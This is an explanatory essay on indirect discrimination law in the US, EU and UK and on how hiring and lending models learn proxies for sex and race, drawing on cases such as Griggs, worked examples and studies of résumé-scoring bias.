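# Indirect discrimination law and the proxies that AI models learn

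## What indirect discrimination is and how courts test for it

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. American lawyers call it disparate impact. For example, a minimum height for police recruits applies equally to everyone, but far more women than men fall below it. Courts developed the concept for rules like this, which someone had devised, written down and could defend in court. Employers, banks and public authorities now also sort people with machine-learning models, computer programs that derive patterns from past data. Those patterns can have the same unequal effect, even though there may be no rule to point to.

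### The basic terms

A protected characteristic is a trait on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination, and the list varies by jurisdiction. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Its central provisions are in *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code. Other federal statutes cover age and disability.

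Mezei and Träger's *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU* lists the European Union's equality directives, which each member state must turn into national law. One covers racial and ethnic origin in work, education, social protection, and goods and services. Another covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in the workplace, and several more cover sex. If a bank's lending model turns down a 60-year-old, that person has no age claim under the workplace directive, though national law may go further. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty of the Council of Europe, has an open-ended list of protected grounds, ending in "other status".

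Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a manager throws away every application from a woman. The nearest US term is disparate treatment. Defendants have little room to justify it. Under the UK Act's definition, only direct age discrimination has a general defence of justification, and in the United States, Congress barred employers from defending intentional discrimination as a business necessity. Indirect discrimination involves a practice that treats everyone alike on its face, and the defendant may justify that practice. The law considers the practice's effect rather than the intent behind it, so defendants cannot escape the prohibition by proving that they meant no harm (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*).

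### Griggs v. Duke Power

The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power ran a generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The company had openly kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where, according to the opinion, the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four operating departments. Duke Power dropped that policy when Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, but it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. New recruits to any other department needed a diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. From September, existing employees without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks near the national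 median for high school graduates, so the tests would have excluded about half of all graduates.

These requirements applied to Black and white workers alike, but they excluded a much larger share of Black workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

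The Court of Appeals had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements and let them stand. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the judgment in an opinion by Chief Justice Warren Burger. Burger was willing to accept that Duke Power meant well, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training. But good intent, he wrote, "does not redeem" procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to measuring ability to do the job. Congress had directed the statute at consequences, and the employer had to show that a requirement had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power could not show this, because it had adopted both requirements without meaningful study, and a vice president testified only that the company thought they would generally improve the quality of the work force.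 Meanwhile, employees who had never met either requirement continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions in the departments where the requirements now applied.

Burger's opinion still allowed employers to use tests and diploma requirements that measured job performance, even if the results differed widely between groups. It did not address whether an employer could keep such a test when a less harmful one would have worked as well, a question that came into the law later.

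The European Court of Human Rights decided a similar case in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Czech authorities used tests of intellectual capacity to decide which children went to special schools for pupils with learning disabilities, and a disproportionate number of Roma children were placed in them. The Court found indirect discrimination. According to its *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), it reasoned that the tests were designed with the mainstream Czech population in mind and that nobody analysed the results in light of the Roma children's particular situation.

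### The order of the test

Courts first require the claimant to show that a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The defendant must then justify the practice. Even a good justification can fail if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same aim with less harm to the group.

The steps are easiest to see in the United States, because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues) recounts that Congress did so after the Supreme Court weakened disparate impact claims in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). As the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, explains to workers, the employer must show at the second step that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance because it predicts who will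 perform well. At the third step, the worker can still win by pointing to a different practice that would meet the employer's needs, though under the statute the employer must also have refused to adopt it. Congress directed courts to interpret "alternative employment practice" according to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

In the EU and the UK, the test has no separate step for less discriminatory alternatives. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which covers sex discrimination at work, requires the means to be "appropriate and necessary", and a practice is hardly necessary if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim. Formally, then, a European employer has to address the alternatives as part of its defence, whereas an American claimant has to identify one.

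| Law | Key wording | What the claimant must show | What the defendant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: sex discrimination at work (European Union directive, Articles 2 and 19) | An "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that "would put persons of one sex at a particular disadvantage" | Facts from which a court may presume discrimination | That there was no breach, for example because the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary |
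| European Convention, Article 14 (European Court of Human Rights guide) | "Disproportionately prejudicial effects of a general policy or measure", though "couched in neutral terms" | A difference in treatment from others in a relevantly similar situation, which may consist in the measure's effect on a group | A legitimate aim, a link between the aim and the measure, and means in reasonable proportion to the aim |
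| UK: *Equality Act 2010*, section 19 | A "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group "at a particular disadvantage" | That the practice applies to others too, and that it disadvantages, or would disadvantage, both the group and the claimant | That the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim" |
| US: Title VII (U.S. Code, § 2000e–2(k)) | "A particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" | That the practice causes the impact; if the employer justifies it, that an alternative exists which the employer refuses to adopt | That the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" |

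Complaints under the Convention are brought against states, so the Strasbourg court can consider a private employer's conduct only through what the state did or failed to do about it. Article 14 bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. A later protocol extends the ban to any right set forth by law, but only twenty states have ratified it. The US row gives the statute as Congress wrote it, but *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US government's Office of Legal Counsel, disputes that liability for effects alone is constitutional. The opinion leaves Title VII and private lawsuits in place, according to *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026).

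The EU and UK texts also cover policies that "would put" people at a disadvantage. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* confirm that a policy can amount to indirect discrimination if it would disadvantage a person when applied, so a claimant need not always wait until they are harmed.

### Weighing the harm against the aim

American and European law differ mainly when the defendant has a decent case. Suppose an employer proves that its selection method finds slightly better staff than any other available method, but the method excludes a large share of the women who apply. Under the text of Title VII, the American claimant loses because the practice is job-related, no alternative serves the employer as well, and the statute has no further stage at which a judge could decide that a slight gain doesn't justify so much exclusion. A judge can still doubt the employer's proof that the method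 is job-related, but this doesn't involve weighing the harm.

European and UK courts can do this weighing. Under Article 14, the European Court of Human Rights looks for a "reasonable relationship of proportionality" between means and aim, and for a fair balance between the community's interests and the individual's rights. The UK's word "proportionate" also allows weighing. The EU directive is less explicit. Its phrase "appropriate and necessary" could be read as two questions about effectiveness alone, so whether courts weigh under the directive depends on how judges understand proportionality.

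Claimants can still lose when a court weighs a measure's harm against its justification. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that a ban on covering the face in public had specific negative effects on Muslim women who wished to wear the full-face veil, but held that the ban was justified.

### A rule someone wrote and a pattern a model learned

Duke Power's diploma requirement was a specified criterion, meaning that people at the company chose it and wrote it down. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected characteristic. A learned proxy, by contrast with a specified criterion, is one that a model formed in training without anyone choosing it. The technical change behind learned proxies is fairly recent. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) contrasts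 the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, into which specialists had to put the knowledge by hand, with machine learning, where developers supply a task and many examples and the software finds the correlations. It also describes an early case from the 1980s, in which a UK medical school with too many applicants built a computer program on the admission files of earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, much as the human selectors before it apparently had.

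The following case is similar, but its facts and figures are invented. An employer trains a model on its past hiring decisions and uses it to screen 10,000 applicants, 6,000 men and 4,000 women. The model never receives an applicant's sex as an input, but hobbies, schooling and much else in an application can correlate with sex, and the model can learn those correlations in training. Banks and colleagues give a similar example of a lender whose model never receives race as an input but links default to particular retailers, banks and census tracts, which predict default partly because they correlate with race.

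Each stage of the test for indirect discrimination developed around specified criteria, so each is harder to apply to a pattern that a model learned and nobody chose. The lack of choice therefore matters in law, even though intent is irrelevant.

Title VII normally requires a claimant to show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes the impact. The workers in *Griggs* could point to the diploma requirement, but the women in the invented case do not know which features led to their rejection and may have to challenge the model as a whole. Title VII makes an exception for a decision process whose elements are "not capable of separation for analysis", which might or might not cover a model. The Strasbourg case law is less strict. In *Zarb Adami v. Malta* (2006), the law on jury service treated men and women alike, but because of how juror lists were compiled and exemptions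 worked, only a negligible percentage of women served. The Court found indirect discrimination in that established practice, so a claim there can succeed without a discriminatory written rule.

Evidence of the disadvantage is also harder to obtain. Anyone could use North Carolina census data to see the effect of a diploma requirement, but a model's effect shows up only in its outputs, which the employer holds. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose website automatically denies a woman's loan application. She doesn't see the reason or whether the system denies loans to a disproportionate share of women, and the bank may not know either.

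Since January 2024, section 19A of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* has also allowed a person outside the protected group to claim if the practice puts him at substantively the same disadvantage. If the invented model marked people down for career breaks, and this affected women most, a man with a career break might also have a claim, but he would first have to find out what the model was doing.

A learned proxy may be easier for the defendant to justify. Duke Power had no study to support its requirements, but a trained model comes with a statistical link to some outcome, because training finds one. Mezei and Träger expect developers to plead predictive accuracy as a proportionate justification. The strength of that defence depends on what the model predicts. The invented employer trained its model on its own past hiring decisions, so a high accuracy score would show that the model reproduces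 those decisions, not that the people it selects are good at the work. In *Griggs*, Burger required that a test "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", and a record of past hiring preferences does not obviously measure either.

Duke Power's alternatives included dropping the diploma requirement or replacing it with a test of the skills each department needed. An employer can't delete a learned proxy the way it can delete a written requirement, so the alternative to a model is often another model with different training data, inputs or target. The employer or its supplier is far better placed to build and try one than a rejected applicant is. This disadvantage matters most in the United States, where the statute requires the claimant to show the alternative.

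## How a model learns a proxy that nobody chose

The invented employer's model is trained on a file of past applications. Each record holds the details of one application, known as features, and the manager's decision on it, known as the target. A program predicts the decisions from the features, measures its error, and adjusts the weight on each feature to reduce that error. After many rounds the error stops shrinking, and the weights at that point are the model. Nobody has to explain why a feature improves the predictions. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) contrasts this with traditional statistical modelling, in which a person starts from an idea of what causes the outcome.

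Suppose the file covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications, and that managers invited 500 of the men and 300 of the women to an interview. Without any features, the best prediction is a 40% chance for everyone. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, which is 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. The average error of the 40% prediction is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. A model given each applicant's sex can predict 50% for men and 30% for women, which lowers the average error to 0.23. Training favours even a gain this small. Because the men and women are equally qualified, sex improves the predictions only because the managers favoured men, and any feature that correlates with sex can improve them for the same reason.

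### Why deleting the characteristic does not remove it

The features left in a file can reveal a person's sex even after a programmer deletes it as a precaution. The same is true of race, which programmers in the United States tend to delete, according to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, to comply with American law, which favours colour-blind decisions.

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and a set of yes/no features that each predict a person's sex correctly 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. One might be a hobby that 60% of men and 40% of women list. Suppose also that the features are independent within each sex, so that knowing one of a man's answers doesn't help to predict his others. A majority vote of three features is then correct whenever at least two of them are, which happens with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65%. The same calculation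 for larger numbers of features gives the second column of the table. The other two columns show the results for a model trained on the 2,000 past applications with that vote as its only input.

| Features in the vote | Sex guessed correctly | Average error | Gap between men's and women's average predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.2396 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 11 | about 75% | 0.2374 | 5 points |
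| 25 | 85% | 0.2352 | 10 points |
| 101 | 98% | 0.2308 | 18 points |
| Sex itself | 100% | 0.2300 | 20 points |

With 101 weak features, the model reproduces nearly all of the managers' preference for men without receiving anyone's sex. Accuracy rises more slowly as real features are added, because they overlap. Someone who plays in a football team may well coach one too, so the second fact adds little to the first. Eleven exact copies of one feature would still give the correct guess only 60% of the time. But an application contains many details, and *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online text, warns that features which each predict a characteristic slightly may together predict it accurately.

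The table also shows that deletion can help. If the only remaining clue is one weak feature, the gap falls from 20 points to less than one. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reconsiders the case for leaving the characteristic out, partly because models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, can differ substantially in fairness. How much deletion achieves depends on what else is in the data, and a job application contains many clues. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes the written language of a résumé as the richest clue to an applicant's gender, and cites studies suggesting that employers may notice such clues even when the name is missing.

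Deleting the proxies as well is hard because programmers have no agreed definition of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that well-known proxies such as zip code may correlate with race less closely than online purchases or location data do. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a firm removes the obvious proxies, the model relies on less obvious ones. In their example, an insurer withholds genetic test results and family history from its model, which uses television habits, spending and location instead.

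The vote in the table measures proxy capacity, which is how well a feature or combination of features reveals a protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) separates this from proxy use, which is how far the model's output depends on those features. A photograph may reveal skin colour to a face-recognition program that does not use it to anyone's disadvantage. If the invented managers had invited equally qualified men and women at the same rate, guessing sex would not have reduced the error, and training would not have favoured features for revealing sex.

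### How the link with the group gets into the data

A model can learn to disadvantage a group from the target its developer chose, from the human decisions in its training records, or from features that predict the target well and also happen to reveal who belongs to the group. One model may have all three problems, but each needs a different fix.

Someone has to choose what the model predicts, because nobody can measure a "good employee" directly. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC that an employer has to define the phrase in specific, measurable terms, and that some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others. The testimony drew on their forthcoming law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016).

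A health-care program became the standard example in 2019, when Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of it in *Science*. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* recounts that the program used past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need and so gave Black patients lower risk scores. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still be wrong about who needed care. Removing features would not have fixed this, because the developers had built the program to predict the wrong thing.

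A model can learn to discriminate when developers treat past human decisions as correct answers. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may learn to do the same. Performance records may also be biased. If managers have underrated disabled staff who work as well as their colleagues, the model will learn that disabled people perform worse. Records can also include too few people from some groups. If few older people have held a job, and those who excelled at it had different credentials from their younger colleagues, the model will mostly learn to recognize successful young employees.

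In the 1980s, a British medical school used a program that imitated its selectors. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) reports that the employee who wrote the program set negative weights by hand for being female and for being non-Caucasian. An investigator could read those weights in the code. A model trained on the same files today could reach a similar result from features such as schools and phrasing, with no line in the code that mentions sex or ethnicity.

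Features can also cause a disadvantage even when the target is sensible and the records are accurate. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict which employees would soon leave. One of the tool's best predictors was the distance between home and work. Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, that distance can also reveal ethnicity, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how close such a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how useful a feature must be to justify keeping it.

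### Two reasons why a feature predicts

Commuting distance might predict which employees leave because long journeys wear people out, or because it reveals ethnicity and some employers treat minority staff badly enough to make them leave. The effect on applicants could be the same either way. Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" only for features that are predictive at least partly because of what they reveal about a protected characteristic.

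They illustrate this with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, which indicates genetic risk. The model therefore discriminates by proxy on the basis of genetics. If the insurer gave it each customer's genetic information, membership would probably no longer help it predict claims.

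The higher price also has a disparate impact on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call it proxy discrimination by race. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already knew each customer's race, provided that factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

In the invented case, hobbies that men list more often than women predict interviews because the managers favoured men. Those hobbies would lose their predictive power if the employer put sex back into the model. If the managers also preferred applicants with a licence that the job requires, and fewer women held one, the licence would still predict interviews after sex was put back.

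People who use a model may not know why a proxy predicts an outcome. Car and home insurers base prices partly on credit records, which do predict claims. Critics suspect that this is because the records reveal income or race, while Prince and Schwarcz report that much of the available evidence points to how careful policyholders are. An insurer can profit from the correlation without knowing which explanation is right.

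Both kinds of feature can lead to a claim of indirect discrimination, and whether a very close proxy amounts to direct discrimination is a separate legal question. The distinction between the two kinds affects what developers can do about them. If sex or race predicts an outcome only through something measurable, such as a college degree, a developer can supply that information, and a proxy will add less to the model's predictions. If the characteristic has predictive power that no other data capture more directly, as genetic risk may for an insurer, more data will only help the model find better substitutes. Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination practically inevitable in that situation. Their argument is weaker for ordinary hiring, where skills and experience are at least partly measurable, unless the target itself records a preference for one group.

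### Evidence from a hiring system in use

Researchers rarely see the output of commercial hiring models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The models, which are not language models, score how applicants play 12 or 16 online games rather than scoring their résumés. The games are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism.

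For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model therefore learns to identify people who resemble those already in the job, which isn't the same as identifying people who would do it well. If the employer's earlier hiring was skewed, the employees it chooses as examples could pass that skew on to the model.

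Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a selection ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 warning threshold in US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.62% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications.

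These disparities arose even though the data contained no names, schools or hobbies, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. The study does not identify which aspects of game-play produced them, so it is unclear whether those aspects were predictive because they revealed race or for some other reason. It also has no independent measure of whether the recommended applicants were better at the job. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem.

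A pattern learned by one supplier's models can also affect an applicant at several employers. Applicants could take the pymetrics tests only once every 330 days, and 42 of the models served more than one company. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent.

### Language models

The developer of a large language model trains it on an enormous body of text and then adjusts its behaviour, often with human feedback. An employer can then ask the model to score a résumé without doing any training. Every word of the résumé may affect the score, and the model has no fixed list of features from which the employer could delete one. The associations behind the score may come from the developer's training rather than from the employer's past decisions.

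In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues tested whether a name alone changes a résumé's score. They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés, drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, and gave each résumé a name that signals sex and race. Five models, all since replaced by newer ones, scored the résumés from 0 to 100: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3-70b, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the qualifications were random, they were equal on average across groups, so any systematic difference in scores had to come from the names.

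GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points and white women 0.22 points above white men with comparable résumés, and Black men 0.30 points below them. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants pass, Black women's chance of passing was 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, white women's was 1.4 points higher and Black men's was 1.4 points lower. Across the five models, the differences in hiring probability were roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models favoured women and most marked Black men down. In an earlier version of the study (2024), which covered 20 entry-level jobs and only GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers added a full job advertisement to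 the instructions, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

Other experiments give conflicting results on race. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured both women and non-white candidates. They tested 11 models and changed only names and pronouns, as Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* explains. They suspect this comes from the later stage of training, when developers try to correct biases. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports an experiment in which models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. An employer therefore cannot assume that a language model will repeat the familiar prejudices of human recruiters, or that a result for one model will hold for another.

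In real résumés, hobbies, career breaks and phrasing vary with sex. An and colleagues randomised the qualifications to break those links and isolate the effect of the name. Their results show how models respond to the name, which an employer could delete. The women in the invented case would need to know how much a model would still infer about sex from the rest of a real résumé, and the results don't show this.

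## Whether a learned proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination

The women in the invented case must decide early which kind of discrimination to allege. The employer can answer a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but this argument is usually unavailable against a claim of direct discrimination. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that EU law allows only a few narrow, defined exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023) mentions exceptions for genuine occupational requirements and some rules on age.

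A learned proxy seems to be indirect discrimination, because the model never receives an applicant's sex and treats identical applications identically. Most scholars take this view, according to Parviainen (2024) in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*. But Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that a narrow focus on indirect discrimination is legally flawed, because some common forms of algorithmic bias might be direct discrimination.

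Their argument can be made in Europe because direct discrimination there does not require intent, as *It's complicated* (2025) points out. If an employer's paper scoring sheet deducts five points from anyone who attended a girls' school, the employer is liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. Kelly-Lyth sees no reason for a different result when software makes the deduction.

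### What a claimant would have to prove

Weerts and colleagues, who include all three of those scholars, turned the argument into a two-part test. First, a feature or combination of features must be "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, which is a demanding form of proxy capacity. Second, the model must use that proxy to the claimant's disadvantage.

The proxy must significantly influence the result, but it needn't be the main reason for it. In the UK case *B v A*, an employer dismissed a woman after her relationship with her manager broke down. She argued that this would not have happened to a man. The tribunal rejected the claim because the breakdown was the reason for the dismissal and her sex was only part of the background.

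Once a claimant proves both parts, the employer generally cannot defend the model by showing that it predicts well. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. The case concerned sex itself, not a proxy, but the same reasoning would apply to a proxy that the court treated as equivalent to sex.

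### Where courts have drawn the line

Pregnancy is the clearest example of an inextricable link. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy could be direct sex discrimination. Such a decision can disadvantage only women, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

UK judges require an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the characteristic. They usually cite *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), about a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone under 60 paid, but between 60 and 64 only men did. Under the UK rule, everyone a criterion harms must have the characteristic, though it need not harm everyone who has it.

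The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *Hay* (2013), a collective agreement gave special leave and a bonus to employees who married, but not to those who entered a civil partnership. Same-sex couples could not marry at the time, and the court found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, even though opposite-sex couples in civil partnerships were also denied these benefits.

*WABE* (2021) concerned employers that banned religious signs at work. The court held that a ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, since everyone may have a religion or belief. But it said that a ban on only "conspicuous, large-sized" signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a large sign such as a head covering. The narrower ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge, so it would not affect only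 people whose religion requires a large sign.

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a car loan and money-laundering rules, the court refused to find an inextricable link between country of birth and ethnic origin. It said that ethnic origin depends on several factors and that nobody can presume each country has only one ethnic origin. Even a perfect match in the data may not overcome this objection. Weerts and colleagues examined a US census dataset in which all 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. The researchers doubted that a court would accept the link, because the group was so small and there was no reason to think that these people would have come from a different country if their race had been different.

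Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that direct discrimination requires a deterministic relationship between the proxy and the protected characteristic, while a probabilistic one is enough for indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that no court has said this explicitly. Kelly-Lyth notes that the Court of Justice has not settled whether the overlap must be nearly 100%, or whether 90% or 80% would be enough. Parviainen suggests looking at what proportion of the people harmed have the characteristic and what proportion of the protected group the proxy shuts out completely. On this approach, a link is likely if either is close to 100%.

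The choice between those proportions can decide a case. Parviainen discusses a real screening tool that, according to an audit, favoured applicants who were called Jared or had played lacrosse at high school. A preference for applicants called Jared excludes nearly all women, so Parviainen considers the name inextricably linked to sex, but is doubtful about lacrosse, which some women play. Suppose ten of the 6,000 men in the invented case are called Jared. The preference would disadvantage all 4,000 women and 5,990 men, so women would be about 40% of the people harmed. A UK judge who applied the exact correspondence test to everyone harmed would probably reject the claim.

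### Two harmless features that combine into an exact proxy

A model can also form an exact proxy by combining features that reveal little separately. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that admitted only boys before becoming mixed. Attendance does not establish that someone is male, because the school now has female graduates, and neither does being above a certain age. But if everyone above that age who attended the school is a man, requiring both conditions excludes all women.

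The invented model might contain the reverse of this example. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 applicants, 70 women and 30 men, attended a school that admitted only girls until 2005. Some 2,500 of all applicants left school before 2005, and 1,000 of them are women. Only 40 applicants both attended this school and left before 2005, and all of them are women. If the model lowers their scores because of that combination, everyone it harms in this way is a woman, and the proxy meets even the UK test.

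The result depends on how the model combines the features. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, can single out the 40. A model that deducts points for the school and separately for an early leaving date would also mark down the 30 men who attended later. The employer could not tell the two models apart from a list of their inputs.

### Why most learned proxies are harder to fit

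Most learned proxies are unlikely to be exact. In the earlier calculation, a vote of 25 weak features guessed sex correctly 85% of the time, so a model using that vote would mark down some men as well as women. Parviainen makes a similar point about a system that rejects applications containing the word "maternity". It would reject a man who had worked on a maternity ward and miss many mothers.

Adding features can make a proxy more accurate, but also harder to explain to a judge. With 101 features, the vote was right 98% of the time. Courts have not said how complex a proxy may be, but Weerts and colleagues expect them to accept at least some combinations. The link in the school example has an obvious reason, but none is apparent in Parviainen's example of a system that combines the speed of an applicant's eye movements, background noise, browser version and the time taken to complete a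 video interview. A claimant would struggle to show that such a combination stands in for anything, and Parviainen thinks courts could rarely find an inextricable link for the most opaque systems.

Critics also dispute the "but for" question that Weerts and colleagues use to explain the cases: would the criterion have applied to this person but for their sex, race or religion? Some object that the answer can't be tested, because nobody can change a person's sex or race and observe the result. Others argue that sex and race are social positions, which lose their meaning if an analyst treats them as attributes that can be changed in isolation. Supporters reply that an auditor who asks the question has to state exactly what is supposed to have caused the treatment. Courts still use hypothetical comparators, but neither UK nor EU courts have held that "but for" reasoning settles a case by itself,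 and it was not enough for the woman's claim in *B v A*.

### Bias copied from past decisions

A claimant who cannot prove an inextricable link may be able to rely on the reasons for the treatment. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria installed meters at inaccessible heights in Roma districts, apparently because Roma residents were allegedly damaging meters and making unlawful connections. The Court of Justice said this could be direct discrimination if ethnic origin "determined the decision to impose the treatment", and left the national court to decide whether it had.

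Kelly-Lyth argues that similar reasoning should apply to a model that learns from biased human decisions. UK law already treats a manager's unconscious bias as direct discrimination, and on this argument it should treat a model that reproduces the bias the same way. The argument fits the invented facts well, because the model learned from managers who favoured men over equally qualified women.

A test about human reasons is difficult to apply to a model. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards a person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating them badly. A model does not regard anything as a reason, so a claimant would have to find the reason in the managers' decisions and trace it through the model's training. Weerts and colleagues leave this kind of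 claim out of their framework because judges have handled unconscious bias intuitively and have not produced a test that would apply to machines.

Kelly-Lyth also accepts that it can be hard to tell copied bias from a genuine sign of ability. Slow speech might predict good sales because it helps customers to understand, or because the customers prefer men and men speak more slowly. In the second case, the model is largely predicting sex, and an employer cannot use its customers' preferences as an excuse. Parviainen is also concerned that nearly all real-world data may reflect past inequality, and that removing every trace of it may not be feasible. If any trace were enough to raise a presumption of direct discrimination, many employers would have to prove that they had not discriminated.

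### The case for indirect discrimination

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent UK version of the opposing view. It considers systems that withhold or flag a prediction when the model is uncertain, which may happen more often for groups with little training data. The paper accepts in principle that a sufficiently close proxy could lead to direct discrimination. But it considers indirect discrimination the more plausible claim, because uncertainty reflects factors such as data quality and sample size rather than group membership as such. It describes the question as open. A learned proxy for sex may be much closer to sex than uncertainty is, so the paper's conclusion doesn't settle the invented case.

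A broad definition of direct discrimination would also cover features that an employer has good reason to use, such as a licence that the job requires but fewer women hold. Under indirect discrimination, the employer can explain why the licence matters, an opportunity it would lose if any correlation with sex made the treatment direct. Weerts and colleagues avoid this by leaving weaker proxies to indirect discrimination. Their argument is persuasive for the 40 women from the girls' school, but for a loose mixture of hobbies and phrasing, it depends on courts extending the cases considerably.

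Some harms are obviously connected with a group but fit the definition of direct discrimination poorly. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a face-recognition system that works badly for Black women because its training photographs disproportionately showed white men. The system need not use any proxy for race or sex, and existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover it.

### US law and Fagan's proposals

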